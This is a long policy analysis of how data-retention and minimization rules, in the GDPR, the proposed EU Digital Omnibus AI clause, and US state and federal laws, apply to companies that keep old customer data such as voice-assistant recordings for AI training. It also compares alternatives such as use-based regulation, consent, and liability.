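An auditor who opens accounts at many companies, asks each to delete the data and counts how many do can miss copies that customers can't see, as the Alexa case shows. A tester who deleted a recording in early 2019 would have seen both the audio and the text disappear and recorded a success, while the transcript stayed in another database. The pass rate in such a test is therefore an upper limit on the true rate of deletion. After the case, the FTC reminded other companies that they must also delete copies in backups and separate databases.

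Comparing published retention periods, as King and colleagues did for chatbots, tests only what companies promise.

People with access to a company's systems can check more than outsiders can. CNIL's inspectors, for example, could count Free Mobile's old contracts by age. Under its agreement with New York, Illuminate must check every year whether it has deleted what its policies and contracts require, keep the written results for seven years, and give them to the state on request. A separate FTC order makes the company's retention schedule public. Parents can therefore read what Illuminate promises, but the agreement doesn't require anyone to show them the audits of whether it kept those promises.

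Even an honest internal check can fail. Amazon mistakenly believed it had fixed its problem with location data, then kept finding more errors for over two years. This suggests that auditors should search for data that should have been deleted, as CNIL did, instead of asking whether a company has a deletion process, since almost every company can say it does.

### Ireland's supervision of AI products

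Regulators can also step in before a company has collected any data. Many of the world's largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is their lead supervisor for the whole EU. The commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) covers its work on AI products from 2021 to 2025. Companies bring planned products to its supervision staff, who identify risks and recommend changes before the products launch in Europe. Taking part is voluntary, and the commission keeps this work separate from its formal inquiries.

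The commission reports a significant increase in AI cases over the period, partly because of generative AI. It also reports which data protection issues its staff raised most often, but these counts don't measure how many companies broke the rules. An issue could rank high because companies handle it badly or because the staff ask about it every time.

The sample is also selected, but differently from the enforcement cases. A company comes to the commission because it wants to launch something and avoid trouble. A company with a ten-year-old archive and no new product, as may have been true of Free Mobile, has no reason to come. The commission's observations on AI include a section on data minimization but none on storage limitation. That emphasis makes sense for products that don't have users yet, but less sense for a company that wants to train on posts it has stored for a decade.

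Early supervision has one clear advantage: a default is easy to change before launch. When Amazon launched the first Echo in 2014, it set Alexa to keep recordings "forever" by default, and by the time the government sued, the company had years of recordings and transcripts in several databases. A regulator who had objected in 2014 could have prevented most of that buildup. But it would be hard to prove afterward that the objection had made a difference, because there would be no way to count the recordings Amazon hadn't kept.

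## How the wording of a limit decides whether it reaches AI training

Amazon said it kept children's Alexa recordings partly to improve speech recognition. The case settled, so no judge decided how long that purpose could justify keeping them. The same problem arises under any law that ties a limit to a purpose. A company that records someone asking a voice assistant to turn on the lights needs the recording for a few seconds to carry out the request. If the company also names "improving our models" as a purpose, it can argue that it needs the recording for the next model, and then for the one after that. "No longer than necessary" can then mean anything from a few seconds to forever, because the company chooses the purpose.

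Lawmakers can respond by tying the limit to something else, such as a date or the product the customer asked for.

### Four wordings applied to the same recordings

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 sets a deadline for destroying measurements that can identify a person, such as face scans and voiceprints. A company must destroy them once it has achieved its initial purpose in collecting them, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.

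The GDPR ties the limit to a purpose that the company specifies when it collects the data. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle* (2025) compares this with American wordings. It lists 16 states, including Texas and Virginia, that limit collection to what is reasonably necessary for the purposes a company has disclosed to the consumer. Maryland requires the data to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" for providing or maintaining the particular product the consumer asked for. By the end of 2025, Congress and other states had considered and rejected Maryland's standard. The Centre belongs to a law firm, and more than 85 companies help fund it.

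Suppose Dana has used a voice assistant every day for five years. The company has saved every command and a voiceprint that distinguishes Dana from the rest of the household. Its privacy notice says that it uses recordings "to provide the service and improve our products, including AI models". The company now wants to train a better speech recognizer and a program that detects illness from changes in someone's voice, a use nobody had thought of when Dana bought the device. No court has decided such a case, so the answers below are interpretations of the four wordings.

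| Limit | Keep the five-year-old recordings? | Train a better speech recognizer? | Train an illness detector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed period (Illinois) | Yes; the law covers the voiceprint but not the recordings | Yes | Yes, but extracting new voiceprints would need Dana's written consent |
| Necessary for a stated purpose (GDPR) | Only if a stated purpose still requires them | Possibly, if the company has a legal ground and needs this much data | Probably only with Dana's consent, since the purpose is new and concerns health |
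| Necessary for the requested product (Maryland) | Doubtful; carrying out a command rarely requires a permanent recording | Only if improving the recognizer counts as "maintaining" the assistant | The company could not collect recordings for this |
| Consistent with the privacy notice (many states) | Yes | Yes | Arguably, since an illness detector is a product |

The fixed period does the least here, although it sounds strictest. It doesn't cover ordinary recordings, and its three years don't start while Dana keeps using the assistant. A rule to delete every recording 12 months after the company made it would remove four fifths of Dana's archive, but counting the 12 months from Dana's last use would remove nothing. Even the stricter version would let the company train on each recording during its first year, and the trained model would remain after the recording was deleted.

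Maryland's wording stops a company from loosening the limit by rewriting its privacy notice, but the company can still redefine the product. If it sells "an assistant that learns", it can argue that customers asked for the learning too. But while Dana's assistant may need to learn from Dana, it doesn't obviously need to send Dana's recordings to a program that serves everyone else.

Maryland's strict test also governs collection, but reuse of ordinary data that a company has already lawfully collected depends on whether the new purpose is compatible with the disclosed ones. A stricter rule for sensitive data, including voiceprints, also covers later use.

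Under the notice-based wording, the company largely sets its own limit. It needs people's consent to use their data for a purpose that it didn't disclose and that doesn't fit the disclosed ones. This restrains a company that left AI out of its notice, but a company can avoid the restriction by disclosing AI training from the start.

### How European authorities have narrowed the purpose

The GDPR's wording lets a company choose its purpose, but courts and regulators have restricted what it can choose. The French regulator CNIL says in *AI system development* (2026) that developers of general-purpose AI can't define their purpose as broadly as "the development and improvement of an AI system". They must name the type of system, such as a large language model, and the capabilities that are technically feasible. This rules out the vaguest purposes, but a developer can still define a broad one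 by naming a large language model and listing everything it might do.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office applies its rule against keeping data "just in case" to profiling tools, which analyze people's characteristics or behavior. Companies must set a retention period, review it regularly, and erase or anonymize the data when they no longer need it. A company can satisfy the rule more easily if it can point to a training run it has already scheduled.

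A company must also have a legal ground for using the data, which for AI training is often legitimate interest. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted its final guidance on this ground in November 2026. Its *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) require the interest to be lawful, clearly articulated, and "present and effective". A company that only hopes some future algorithm will find a use for the data would struggle to meet these requirements.

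The company must also show that no less intrusive means could reasonably achieve the same result just as effectively. Experiments on old data can therefore serve as legal evidence. A company that got the same results as Cliqz would find it hard to argue that most of its data is necessary for popular searches, though it could make a better case for rare ones. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership recommends that developers ask whether more data brings proportionate improvements or whether "returns flatten". If companies had to answer that question in writing, regulators could check their answers.

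In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's highest court accepted that improving a product might be a legitimate interest, but doubted that this could outweigh the interests of Facebook's users, given how much data Meta gathered about them, and especially where the user was a child. In *Schrems v Meta* (October 2024), it held that data minimization doesn't allow a social network to use all the data it has obtained about a person for targeted advertising, with no limit on time or type of data, even though targeted advertising is a specific purpose.

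Both rulings concerned advertising and personalization on a social network, and neither set a specific retention period. Their reasoning would count against a company that kept every recording forever for any possible improvement. But in May 2025 a regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, noting among other things that users could object. A company would have a harder time defending the use of commands spoken in a kitchen, because they were never public.

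CNIL's rules for a developer that reuses its own customers' data fit Dana's case closely. The developer must test whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose, unless it had foreseen the use and told people about it, people consent, or a law authorizes it. The test considers how closely the purposes are linked, the context of collection, the kind of data, the possible effects on the people concerned, and the safeguards in place. Improving a speech recognizer would do better on nearly every factor than building an illness detector.

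CNIL also requires a retention period for training data, which developers must plan in advance and tell people about. It says developers should in principle delete the data once they no longer need it for daily work, but they may keep it longer to maintain or improve the product if they store it separately and restrict access.

### When the model itself holds personal data

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, covers AI models that are kept longer than their training data. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of someone extracting that data from it is insignificant. The EDPB also warned that training a model unlawfully can make its later use unlawful, unless the developer has anonymized the model.

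CNIL takes the opinion to mean that the GDPR applies to most models trained on personal data. People can therefore ask a developer to remove their data from the model as well as from the dataset. By default, the developer should retrain the model, which may take up to three months, or use reliable filters if retraining would be disproportionate.

A developer can retrain without Dana's recordings only if it still has everyone else's. If it deleted the whole dataset promptly, as storage limitation suggests, it would have to rely on filters. Developers can fairly cite this as a reason to keep training data for a while, but it is a weaker reason to keep data that never went into a current model.

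The EDPB's most specific guidance on AI training would not help Dana, because it excludes data that an organization already holds about its own users. Under *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from July, a developer that copies data from the internet should define precise criteria beforehand, filter out certain kinds of data, skip websites that clearly oppose scraping, and delete or anonymize personal data as soon as possible. The GDPR still applies to the archives that companies built up themselves, such as old chats, posts and recordings, but only more general guidance covers them.

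### The EU's proposed clause on AI

The EU may now change the GDPR's wording. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus included a new Article 88c for the GDPR. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the article would recognize developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest. Companies would still have to show that the processing was necessary, balance their interests against people's, and provide safeguards, including data minimization and an unconditional right to object.

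In the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, an April 2026 draft rejected the article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In May, Tar and Newman (2026) reported that the next draft again suggested AI developers could rely on legitimate interest. By September, a draft from Ireland, which held the Council's presidency, contained a full article, renumbered Article 88bis, and the member states agreed on a version of it on October 21.

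The agreed text lets a company rely on legitimate interest instead of consent when it uses personal data to develop or operate an AI system or model. Cornelißen notes that developers often do this already, but that its legality was disputed. The text keeps the balancing test. It also requires safeguards and a right to object for any use of personal data in AI, whatever the legal ground. Sensitive data, such as health information, is allowed in training data only if it gets there incidentally, and a company that finds any must delete it. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

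The right to object in the Council's text looks weaker than the one the Commission proposed, because it refers to the existing right in Article 21 of the GDPR. Outside direct marketing, people must give reasons related to their own situation under that article, and a company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. Dana could have objected to AI training without giving a reason under the Commission's version, but would probably have to give one under the Council's.

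noyb, the advocacy group that Schrems founded, called the agreement "digital expropriation". noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that companies could use nearly all the personal data they have gathered over decades, including data about people who were never their customers. It also points out that the safeguards the Council added already apply to any processing of personal data, so the new article would require nothing extra.

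noyb is right about most of the safeguards, but it overstates the case when it describes AI processing as automatically lawful, because the company's interest would still have to outweigh the person's. In an earlier statement, noyb's *KI* (2026), the group claimed that companies wouldn't need to weigh interests case by case, and also that the weighing would nearly always favor AI. The second prediction is more plausible. If the law names AI development as a legitimate interest, a regulator can hardly dispute that part of the test and has to win on necessity or balance.

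Supporters mainly want certainty. The *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) objected to a draft that mentioned legitimate interest only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that guides how courts read a law but doesn't create rules. Businesses feared that countries would interpret it differently. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), Denmark said that without Article 88c it was hard to see any real simplification for AI. Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister, said in a statement quoted by White that the whole package would cut compliance costs and boost competitiveness.

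Critics outside the privacy movement had different worries. Latvia told the Council of the EU that rules for one technology would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality, the principle that the same rules apply whatever tools a company uses. Under the Council's position, a company that trains a neural network on old recordings would get a special clause, while one that analyzes them with ordinary statistics would not. ETUCE, a European teachers' federation, opposed the change because of students' data in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026). In a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector, 64% opposed letting companies use personal data for AI without first getting consent, even though a looser rule would mean less work for them (Kitson, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, 2026). The sample is small and covers one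 industry.

Article 88bis would settle whether AI development is an acceptable reason to use data, but it would leave storage limitation in place and would not specify how much data that reason justifies or for how long. These questions are hard to separate in practice, because a company that can safely name AI development as a purpose has a reason to keep data for longer than one that can only name the service it sold.

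A less noticed part of the package, a new Article 25a, could matter as much. Under it, data with names and other direct identifiers replaced would not count as personal data for a third party that can't identify the people behind it. If a developer bought transcripts of Dana's commands in that form and couldn't trace them to Dana, none of the GDPR's limits would apply to its use of them. The limits would apply again if it passed the transcripts to someone who could trace them.

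None of this is law yet. The Council's ambassadors failed to agree on October 7 but succeeded two weeks later, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), a German news article, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany objected to other parts of the package and, according to noyb, had wanted to go further on AI, so its vote doesn't show that it opposed the AI clause. The European Parliament has received more than 1,000 amendments and expects to settle its position in February 2027. The two sides must then negotiate a final text, so they will miss the end-of-2026 target that EU leaders set in March (Council of the EU, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026).

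### Data minimization in the SECURE Data Act

In the United States, the House Republicans' SECURE Data Act uses the notice-based wording. It would require companies to limit collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes they have disclosed to users. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) describes the arguments at a House subcommittee hearing on June 3.

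The bill would let people delete their data and opt out of its sale, and would require companies to get consent before using sensitive data. Supporters stressed that these rights would reach people in states without a privacy law, and that businesses would follow one set of rules instead of more than twenty. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the full committee, presented the bill as an alternative to the GDPR and said the United States was competing with China, not Europe.

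Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC answered that companies could keep collecting and using data as they pleased by disclosing it in a policy that few people read and nobody can change. Some Republicans also doubted that notices work. Cliff Bentz of Oregon said he often scrolls quickly through policies and clicks "yes".

Under the bill, the results for Dana would match the last row of the table, so its effect would depend on where Dana lives. In a state with no privacy law, Dana would gain a right to delete the recordings. In Maryland, Dana would probably lose the stricter limit on collection, because the bill would override state laws related to its provisions. Whether it would also override Illinois's biometric law would depend on how courts read that phrase.

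Stricter national wording has come closer to passing before. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which a House committee approved 53 to 2 in 2022, would have limited companies to data needed for the product a person requested, plus a list of permitted purposes. The list included internal research to improve the product for which the company had collected the data, so the company could probably have used Dana's recordings to build a better speech recognizer but not an illness detector. With a strict rule and a written exception, lawmakers at least have to decide openly how much training to allow.

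### Is "necessary" too vague to obey?

Companies complain that they can't tell in advance what "necessary" means. This is a fair objection to punishing honest mistakes, and a small company has little chance of guessing what a regulator will think. A fixed retention period removes this uncertainty, but any number will be too long for some data and too short for other data. Twelve months is far longer than a company needs to keep a command to turn on a light, and perhaps too short for studying how a voice changes with age.

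However, not all industry groups want clearer wording. The joint letter asks for certainty that companies may train AI, while the Centre for Information Policy Leadership asks regulators to apply data minimization in a "contextual and flexible" way. Its main reason is that developers can't always predict which data will matter, because models improve through repeated training. Data that looks useless at first may later fix a flaw. If regulators accepted this option value argument without limits, developers would never have to delete anything. But the Centre wants developers to document why they need to keep each type of data and to review the reason periodically.

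Who interprets a limit may matter more than its wording. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a blog post in favor of looser rules, criticizes member states for dropping a proposal to give a body other than the European Data Protection Board some authority over the meaning of "personal data". It argues that European regulators resist any real boundary on the term. Privacy groups could make the opposite complaint about American states, where often only the attorney general can enforce the law.

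Combining a purpose limit with a time limit avoids some of these problems. Illinois requires deletion when the purpose ends or when a set period expires, whichever comes first, so a company that stretches its purpose must still delete the data by the end of the period. If the same rule applied to recordings, with the period starting when the company makes each one, it would limit how long a company could keep them for a purpose like "improving our models." Lawmakers would still need to choose the period, and the longer they make it, the less it adds to the purpose limit.

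### Sensitive data and bias

AI systems can treat groups unequally, and a developer can't check for this without knowing who belongs to which group. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership gives the example of a hiring tool that may need information on race and gender to avoid unfair choices. It also cites two German regulators who consider processing large datasets to reduce harmful bias compatible with data minimization, and even part of a company's duty to protect people.

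A company can check a system for bias with a fairly small amount of data. Suppose a speech recognizer mishears 10% of commands from speakers with one accent and 15% from speakers with another. A standard statistical test on about 700 people from each group would detect the difference four times out of five. The company could recruit and pay those people, then delete the recordings after the test. Correcting the bias may take much more data than finding it, but the company can collect that data for the purpose instead of keeping everyone's recordings in case a bias appears.

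The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if they met strict conditions, including deleting the data after correcting it. The Commission later proposed extending this exception to other systems. According to the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York (EACCNY), the member states' position kept the condition that the data be strictly necessary. Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, thinks even the 2024 exceptions went too far. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarizes his view that they weaken purpose limitation and the rules on sensitive data where people need them most.

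Sensitive data can also enter training by accident, for example when people tell a voice assistant about their health. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a May 2026 draft of the Omnibus would have excluded anything users typed or said in prompts from the exception for incidental sensitive data. That exclusion would determine much of what a company could use from its chatbot or voice assistant.

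### Research

Old records have led to unplanned discoveries. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership mentions historical patient records that later revealed patterns useful for detecting disease early. A strict purpose rule could prevent such discoveries, so the GDPR has a research exception and CNIL lets scientific researchers state a less detailed purpose at first.

Companies also describe product development as research. Virginia's privacy law, for example, doesn't restrict a company's ability to use data for internal research to "develop, improve, or repair" its products or technology. Training a speech recognizer fits that description, so the research exception may allow most of what the limit was meant to control. A narrower exception could require researchers to publish their results or submit their plan to an outside ethics committee. A university hospital could meet those conditions,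 but they would often put off a company that only wanted a better product.

A necessity requirement can still limit genuine research. The Centre describes a pharmaceutical company that asked CNIL for permission to process the records of every active patient at the medical centers in its prostate cancer study, although most of them didn't have the disease. CNIL refused because the scale was disproportionate.

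### Free speech in the United States

American companies can challenge privacy laws under the First Amendment. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing. The Court treated creating and sharing information as speech, and it objected that Vermont had singled out marketers while letting many others use the same records.

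A developer could argue on this basis that a ban on training with lawfully held data restricts speech. But the Court also suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had allowed disclosure in only a few narrow circumstances, as federal health privacy rules do. In 2021, an Illinois judge let a suit under the state's biometric law proceed against Clearview AI despite the company's free speech defense. Clearview had built a face recognition database from online photos.

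These cases favor general wording. A rule requiring every company to delete voice recordings after a year, whatever it uses them for, looks less like Vermont's law than one requiring only AI developers to delete them. That is an inference from *Sorrell*, since the Supreme Court hasn't ruled on a retention limit of this kind.

### Duties to keep data

Other laws require companies to keep data, as the French accounting rules did for some of Free Mobile's records. Courts can also order companies to keep data during a lawsuit. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chats because the publishers suing it might need them as evidence. The order stopped applying to new chats in late September.

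A retention limit usually has to give way to a court order like this one, so people can't rely on it completely. The order didn't affect OpenAI's business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their chats. A limit on what a company saves therefore protects people from a later court order in a way that a promise of deletion can't.

The GDPR lets a company process personal data to meet a legal obligation only if the obligation comes from EU or member state law. An American court order doesn't qualify, so a company that receives one needs another legal ground for keeping Europeans' chats.

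Lawmakers can let companies keep data to meet legal duties without letting them train AI on it. OpenAI said that it stored the chats it had to preserve for a lawsuit separately and that only a small legal and security team could access them. A law could require both conditions, forbid any use beyond the legal duty and require deletion when that duty ends. Without such wording, a company that must keep chats for a lawsuit has less reason to refuse when its engineers ask to train on them.

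## Other remedies proposed in place of legal limits

Some critics would not legally limit the collection and storage of personal data, because companies can interpret a stated purpose broadly and no fixed retention period suits all data. They would rather regulate how companies use data, let people decide for themselves, make companies pay for the harm they cause, or change how algorithms learn so that nobody needs to keep an archive of the data.

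### Regulating use and leaving collection free

The best-known proposal of this kind came from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and executives who advised President Obama. In *Big Data and Privacy* (2014), PCAST said policy should focus on "uses" of data, meaning events that can harm someone, such as an insurer rejecting a customer because of their location history. Storing the history does not count as a use. PCAST thought governments could enforce rules on collection and retention only with severe and economically damaging measures.

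The advisers started from the same premise as the case for legal limits, that nobody can tell at the time of collection what a dataset will later reveal. They concluded that a company can't find everything it holds about a person, let alone delete it on schedule. They also doubted that anyone could be sure of destroying even a small dataset, because modern systems make so many copies.

Craig Mundie, a Microsoft adviser who sat on the panel's privacy working group, made a similar case that year in his *Foreign Affairs* article "Privacy Pragmatism". He proposed a digital "wrapper" around every piece of personal data that would state how programs may use it. Regulators would register and audit the programs. MIT Technology Review's *Microsoft Thinks DRM Can Solve the Privacy Problem* (2013) compares the idea to the software locks that record companies put on music files and then abandoned as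 ineffective and unpopular. Wrappers for personal data had come up many times in the previous decade without catching on, according to *Data Minding*, a published reply to Mundie.

The most detailed version is *Data Protection Principles for the 21st Century* (Cate, Cullen and Mayer-Schönberger, 2014), a proposed rewrite of the privacy guidelines that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 1980. It drops the requirement to specify a purpose before collecting data. A company could collect anything it obtained lawfully, without deception and in ways people might reasonably expect. The company would then weigh the benefits, harms and safeguards for each use. Uses likely to do little or no harm would need only basic protections, uses likely to cause serious injury would be illegal, and the rest would need safeguards to match the risk.

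Cate and colleagues define use as making decisions about a person, inferring new personal data, or disclosing data to others. This definition excludes storage, so their principles would let a company keep all five years of commands saved by Dana's voice assistant. Building an illness detector would count as a use once the company inferred something about Dana's health, but training a general speech recognizer might not, because it needn't involve any of these things. Their definition of harm also leaves out the reasonable effects of accurate, relevant data "appropriately applied", so a life insurer that correctly spotted a heavy drinker could argue that a higher premium did no harm.

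Rules on how data is used can work. O'Reilly's *In the age of connected devices* gives two American examples: the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which restricts who may use credit data and for what, and the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which stops health insurers and employers from basing decisions on genetic data. Such rules are easiest to enforce when someone can see the result. For example, a lender that turns a person down because of a credit report must tell them, so that person can complain.

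But both of these laws go beyond rules on use. The credit law keeps most negative information out of reports after seven years, and the genetic law generally forbids employers to request or buy genetic information. The credit law's rules on use also did not protect people from theft. In 2017, hackers stole records on about 147 million people from Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus.

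The main reply to use-based regulation is that collecting data is itself risky, as the Equifax breach illustrates. In *Why Collection Matters*, Brookman and Hans (2013) list five dangers that begin when a company collects data: breaches, snooping employees, unwanted new uses, government access, and people censoring themselves because they feel watched. They argue that the company fully controls only the new uses, and that even there it may change its mind, or go bankrupt and have its data sold. One of their examples of snooping is a Google engineer who read teenagers' chats and call logs and used them to manipulate the teenagers.

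Cate and colleagues' principles cover some of the risks of keeping data. They require reasonable security for stored data, make companies liable for foreseeable harm if they break the rules, and treat disclosure to a third party as a use. But a company that keeps data must still obey a valid court order for it. Friedman and Citron (2024) describe police in the United States collecting everyone's personal information with outside help, and argue that this should stop until it meets the requirements of the rule of law.

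A government can also repeal a rule on use while it still holds the data. In 1942 Congress removed the census's confidentiality protections, and the Census Bureau gave the War Department block-by-block data on where Japanese Americans lived. The army then sent many of them to internment camps. The bureau's role became public only in 2000. *Comments on “Big Data and Consumer Privacy in the Internet Economy”* (Bedoya and Vladeck, 2014) uses this case to argue that societies often take decades to recognize a harmful use of data, especially when it hurts an unpopular minority.

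Bedoya and Vladeck also find a contradiction in the PCAST argument. A rule against harmful uses works only if lawmakers can list those uses in advance, yet the advisers argue against collection limits on the grounds that nobody can do this. Bedoya and Vladeck still want use rules to supplement collection limits, because some data collection is unavoidable. Target, an American retailer, worked out which customers were pregnant from their purchases. Those customers would have bought vitamins and maternity clothes under any privacy law, so only a ban on medical profiling would have helped them.

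How a company uses data is also harder to inspect than what data it stores. France's data protection authority could count Free Mobile's old contracts by age, but to check that nobody had used them for a forbidden purpose, it would have needed reliable logs of every search, export and training run.

Commercial interest explains some of the enthusiasm for use rules. Microsoft paid for the meetings that led to the rewritten OECD principles, and Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, sat on the PCAST working group with Mundie. Schneier (2014), in *The Concerted Effort to Remove Data Collection Restrictions*, called the campaign a lobbying effort and guessed that companies expected to loosen restrictions on use once they had the data. Motives don't determine whether an argument is right, but the advisers' prediction about enforcement has held up poorly. In the GDPR's second year, European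 companies stored about a quarter less data than comparable American ones, and the estimated rise in their variable costs was under 1%.

Rules on use therefore work alongside a limit on storage but can't replace one. In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) offers a way to combine them. He agrees that the law should be based on harm and risk, but would apply that test to collection and transfer as well as use.

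### Consent, opt-outs and payment

Some opponents of fixed limits would let each person decide whether a company may collect and keep their data. Privacy advocates often support this too, and *Data Minding* defends consent as the basis for people's rights to see their data, correct it and seek redress. But people's answers depend heavily on how a company asks.

Whether people agree to be contacted can depend on the default option. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse asked people who had finished an online health survey whether they would accept invitations to more. 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to accept, compared with 96% when they had to tick a box to refuse.

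Very few people look for a privacy setting, but many refuse tracking when a screen makes them choose. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (2020), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du, found that only 0.23% of American ad impressions went to people who had used the advertising industry's opt-out program. That figure may understate the number who tried, because the opt-out relied on a cookie and disappeared when someone cleared their browser. When Apple began making iPhone apps ask before tracking people across other companies' apps in 2021, industry estimates put acceptance below half.

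Companies can design consent screens so that more people agree. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues tested cookie banners on 40 people for *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), and consent rose by more than 20 percentage points when they moved the "reject" button off the first page. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Bambauer quotes, asked designers both to seek permission and to avoid defaults that invade privacy. The default largely determines whether data is collected, so a law that requires opt-in consent works partly as a limit on collection.

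To reduce the burden on individuals, the PCAST advisers proposed that a consumer group or app store offer a few privacy profiles. Each person would pick one, and the intermediary would check apps against it. Apple's tracking prompt comes close to this, and no privacy law forced Apple to introduce it. But Apple also sells ads, and in 2025 the French competition authority fined it €150 million over how it had applied the prompt to other companies' apps. The prompt also doesn't let users limit how long an app may keep the data it gathers.

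Paying people for their data might seem fairer than asking for it free, and in principle it could have the same effect as a retention limit. In the supermarket example, keeping old purchase histories earns the chain five cents a person and exposes each person to 20 cents of expected harm. If the chain had to buy permission from shoppers who understood the risk, they would ask for more than five cents, so the chain would delete the histories.

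Real shoppers don't know the risk of sharing their data, and they don't negotiate over amounts as small as five cents. The price they put on privacy also depends on what they already have. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) describes an experiment in which shoppers received either a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that linked purchases to their names, and were then offered a swap. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52% kept it and passed up the extra $2, while only about 10% of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity.

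Companies can also charge people for refusing consent. From November 2023, Meta offered Europeans a choice between paying a monthly fee and seeing personalized ads on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 because the company had not offered a free version that used less personal data. Without a rule requiring such a version, a company can set the fee high enough that almost everyone consents.

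Even a perfect consent screen doesn't protect people who are exposed by someone else's data. If Ann sells data that also reveals something about Ben, Ben has no say. Susser's *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* describes the critics' view that the interest at stake is often social, so individuals shouldn't be the ones deciding. Consent is a particularly poor way to control retention because people give it when a company collects the data, and the risk grows for years afterward. A right to withdraw consent later helps only people who remember that the company exists. California's Delete Act tries to fix this for data brokers, companies that trade in personal data, by letting a resident send one deletion request to every registered broker. But this remedy also depends on a law that requires brokers to respond.

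### Liability for breaches and misuse

If a company had to pay for all the harm its stored data caused, it would keep only the data whose benefit exceeded its full cost, so nobody would need to choose a retention period. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *When Considering Federal Privacy Legislation* makes the related argument that companies' practices should be judged one by one by their effects on consumers, because detailed rules would block useful innovation.

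It is unclear whether breach costs make companies keep less data, because researchers have seldom measured what companies store before and after a breach. In the closest study, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti found that state laws requiring companies to tell people about breaches reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. That drop may have come from companies deleting data or improving their security, or only from customers protecting themselves after a warning.

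The clearest case of liability leading to deletion is Facebook's shutdown of its face recognition system, months after a court approved the $650 million Illinois settlement. Illinois's biometric privacy law lets people claim $1,000 or $5,000 without proving that they lost anything. Liability was effective there because those payments enforce a limit the legislature had already written.

Without a statute like that, victims have to show harm, and Hartzog cites work by Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron on why American courts have struggled to see data breaches as harmful. A 2021 Supreme Court case, *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, shows how this requirement affects stored data. TransUnion, another credit bureau, had marked thousands of people's files with false alerts that they might be on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court let the 1,853 people whose files had gone to other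 businesses claim damages, but not the 6,332 whose files had stayed inside the company. On that reasoning, people can't claim damages in federal court over risky stored data until something happens to it.

Payments for data breaches can also be small. Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million over its 2017 breach, or about $4 for each person affected, though the company spent heavily on repairs as well. A start-up with few assets can't pay even that. Liability also gives companies a reason to keep records longer, because they may need them to defend themselves in court.

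Regulators can avoid the problem of proof by fining companies for the risk itself. The law firm Slaughter and May reviewed a series of British cases and noted that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) treats "potential" harm as enough for enforcement. One breach, at a law firm, affected only 791 people, but their files included sensitive legal advice. Another, at the outsourcing company Capita, affected about 6.7 million. Slaughter and May's *Cyber updates for your radar* reports a further fine of almost £1 million on Staffordshire Water. The US Federal Trade Commission has gone further in its order against Drizly, an alcohol delivery company. In *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work*, Hahn and Alva (2026) read the order as making data minimization and retention limits part of basic security.

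AI may make holding data riskier. *Five steps to protect your organisation from AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), from the ICO, the British regulator, warns that attackers use AI to write convincing phishing messages and to find and exploit weaknesses quickly. It advises companies to keep only the personal data they need, because "the less you hold, the less there is to steal." That is good advice, but it isn't evidence that companies have followed it. *Privacy Has a Hoarding Problem*, an analysis in the trade publication GRC Report, describes AI as also giving companies a reason to keep data, since it makes old archives searchable and useful.

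Faster attacks also don't close the gap between the company's interest and everyone else's. If AI doubles the supermarket chain's yearly chance of a breach from 1% to 2%, the chain's expected gain from keeping the histories falls from $50,000 to $10,000, so it still keeps them. Society's expected loss grows from $150,000 to $390,000, because the expected harm that the chain doesn't pay for also doubles.

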